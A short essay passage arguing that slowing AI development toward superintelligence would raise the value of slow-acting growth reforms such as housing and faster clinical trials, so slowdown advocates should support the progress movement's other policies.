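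A slowdown would also make much of conventional growth policy more valuable. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, a housing reform that takes three years to produce new homes will help no one before then. If it arrives in 2040, people will have had about 11 years in those homes, and faster clinical trials will have had time to save people who would otherwise have died because of the delay. People who want to slow AI down therefore have good reason to support the progress movement's other reforms, even though much of the movement would oppose the slowdown.
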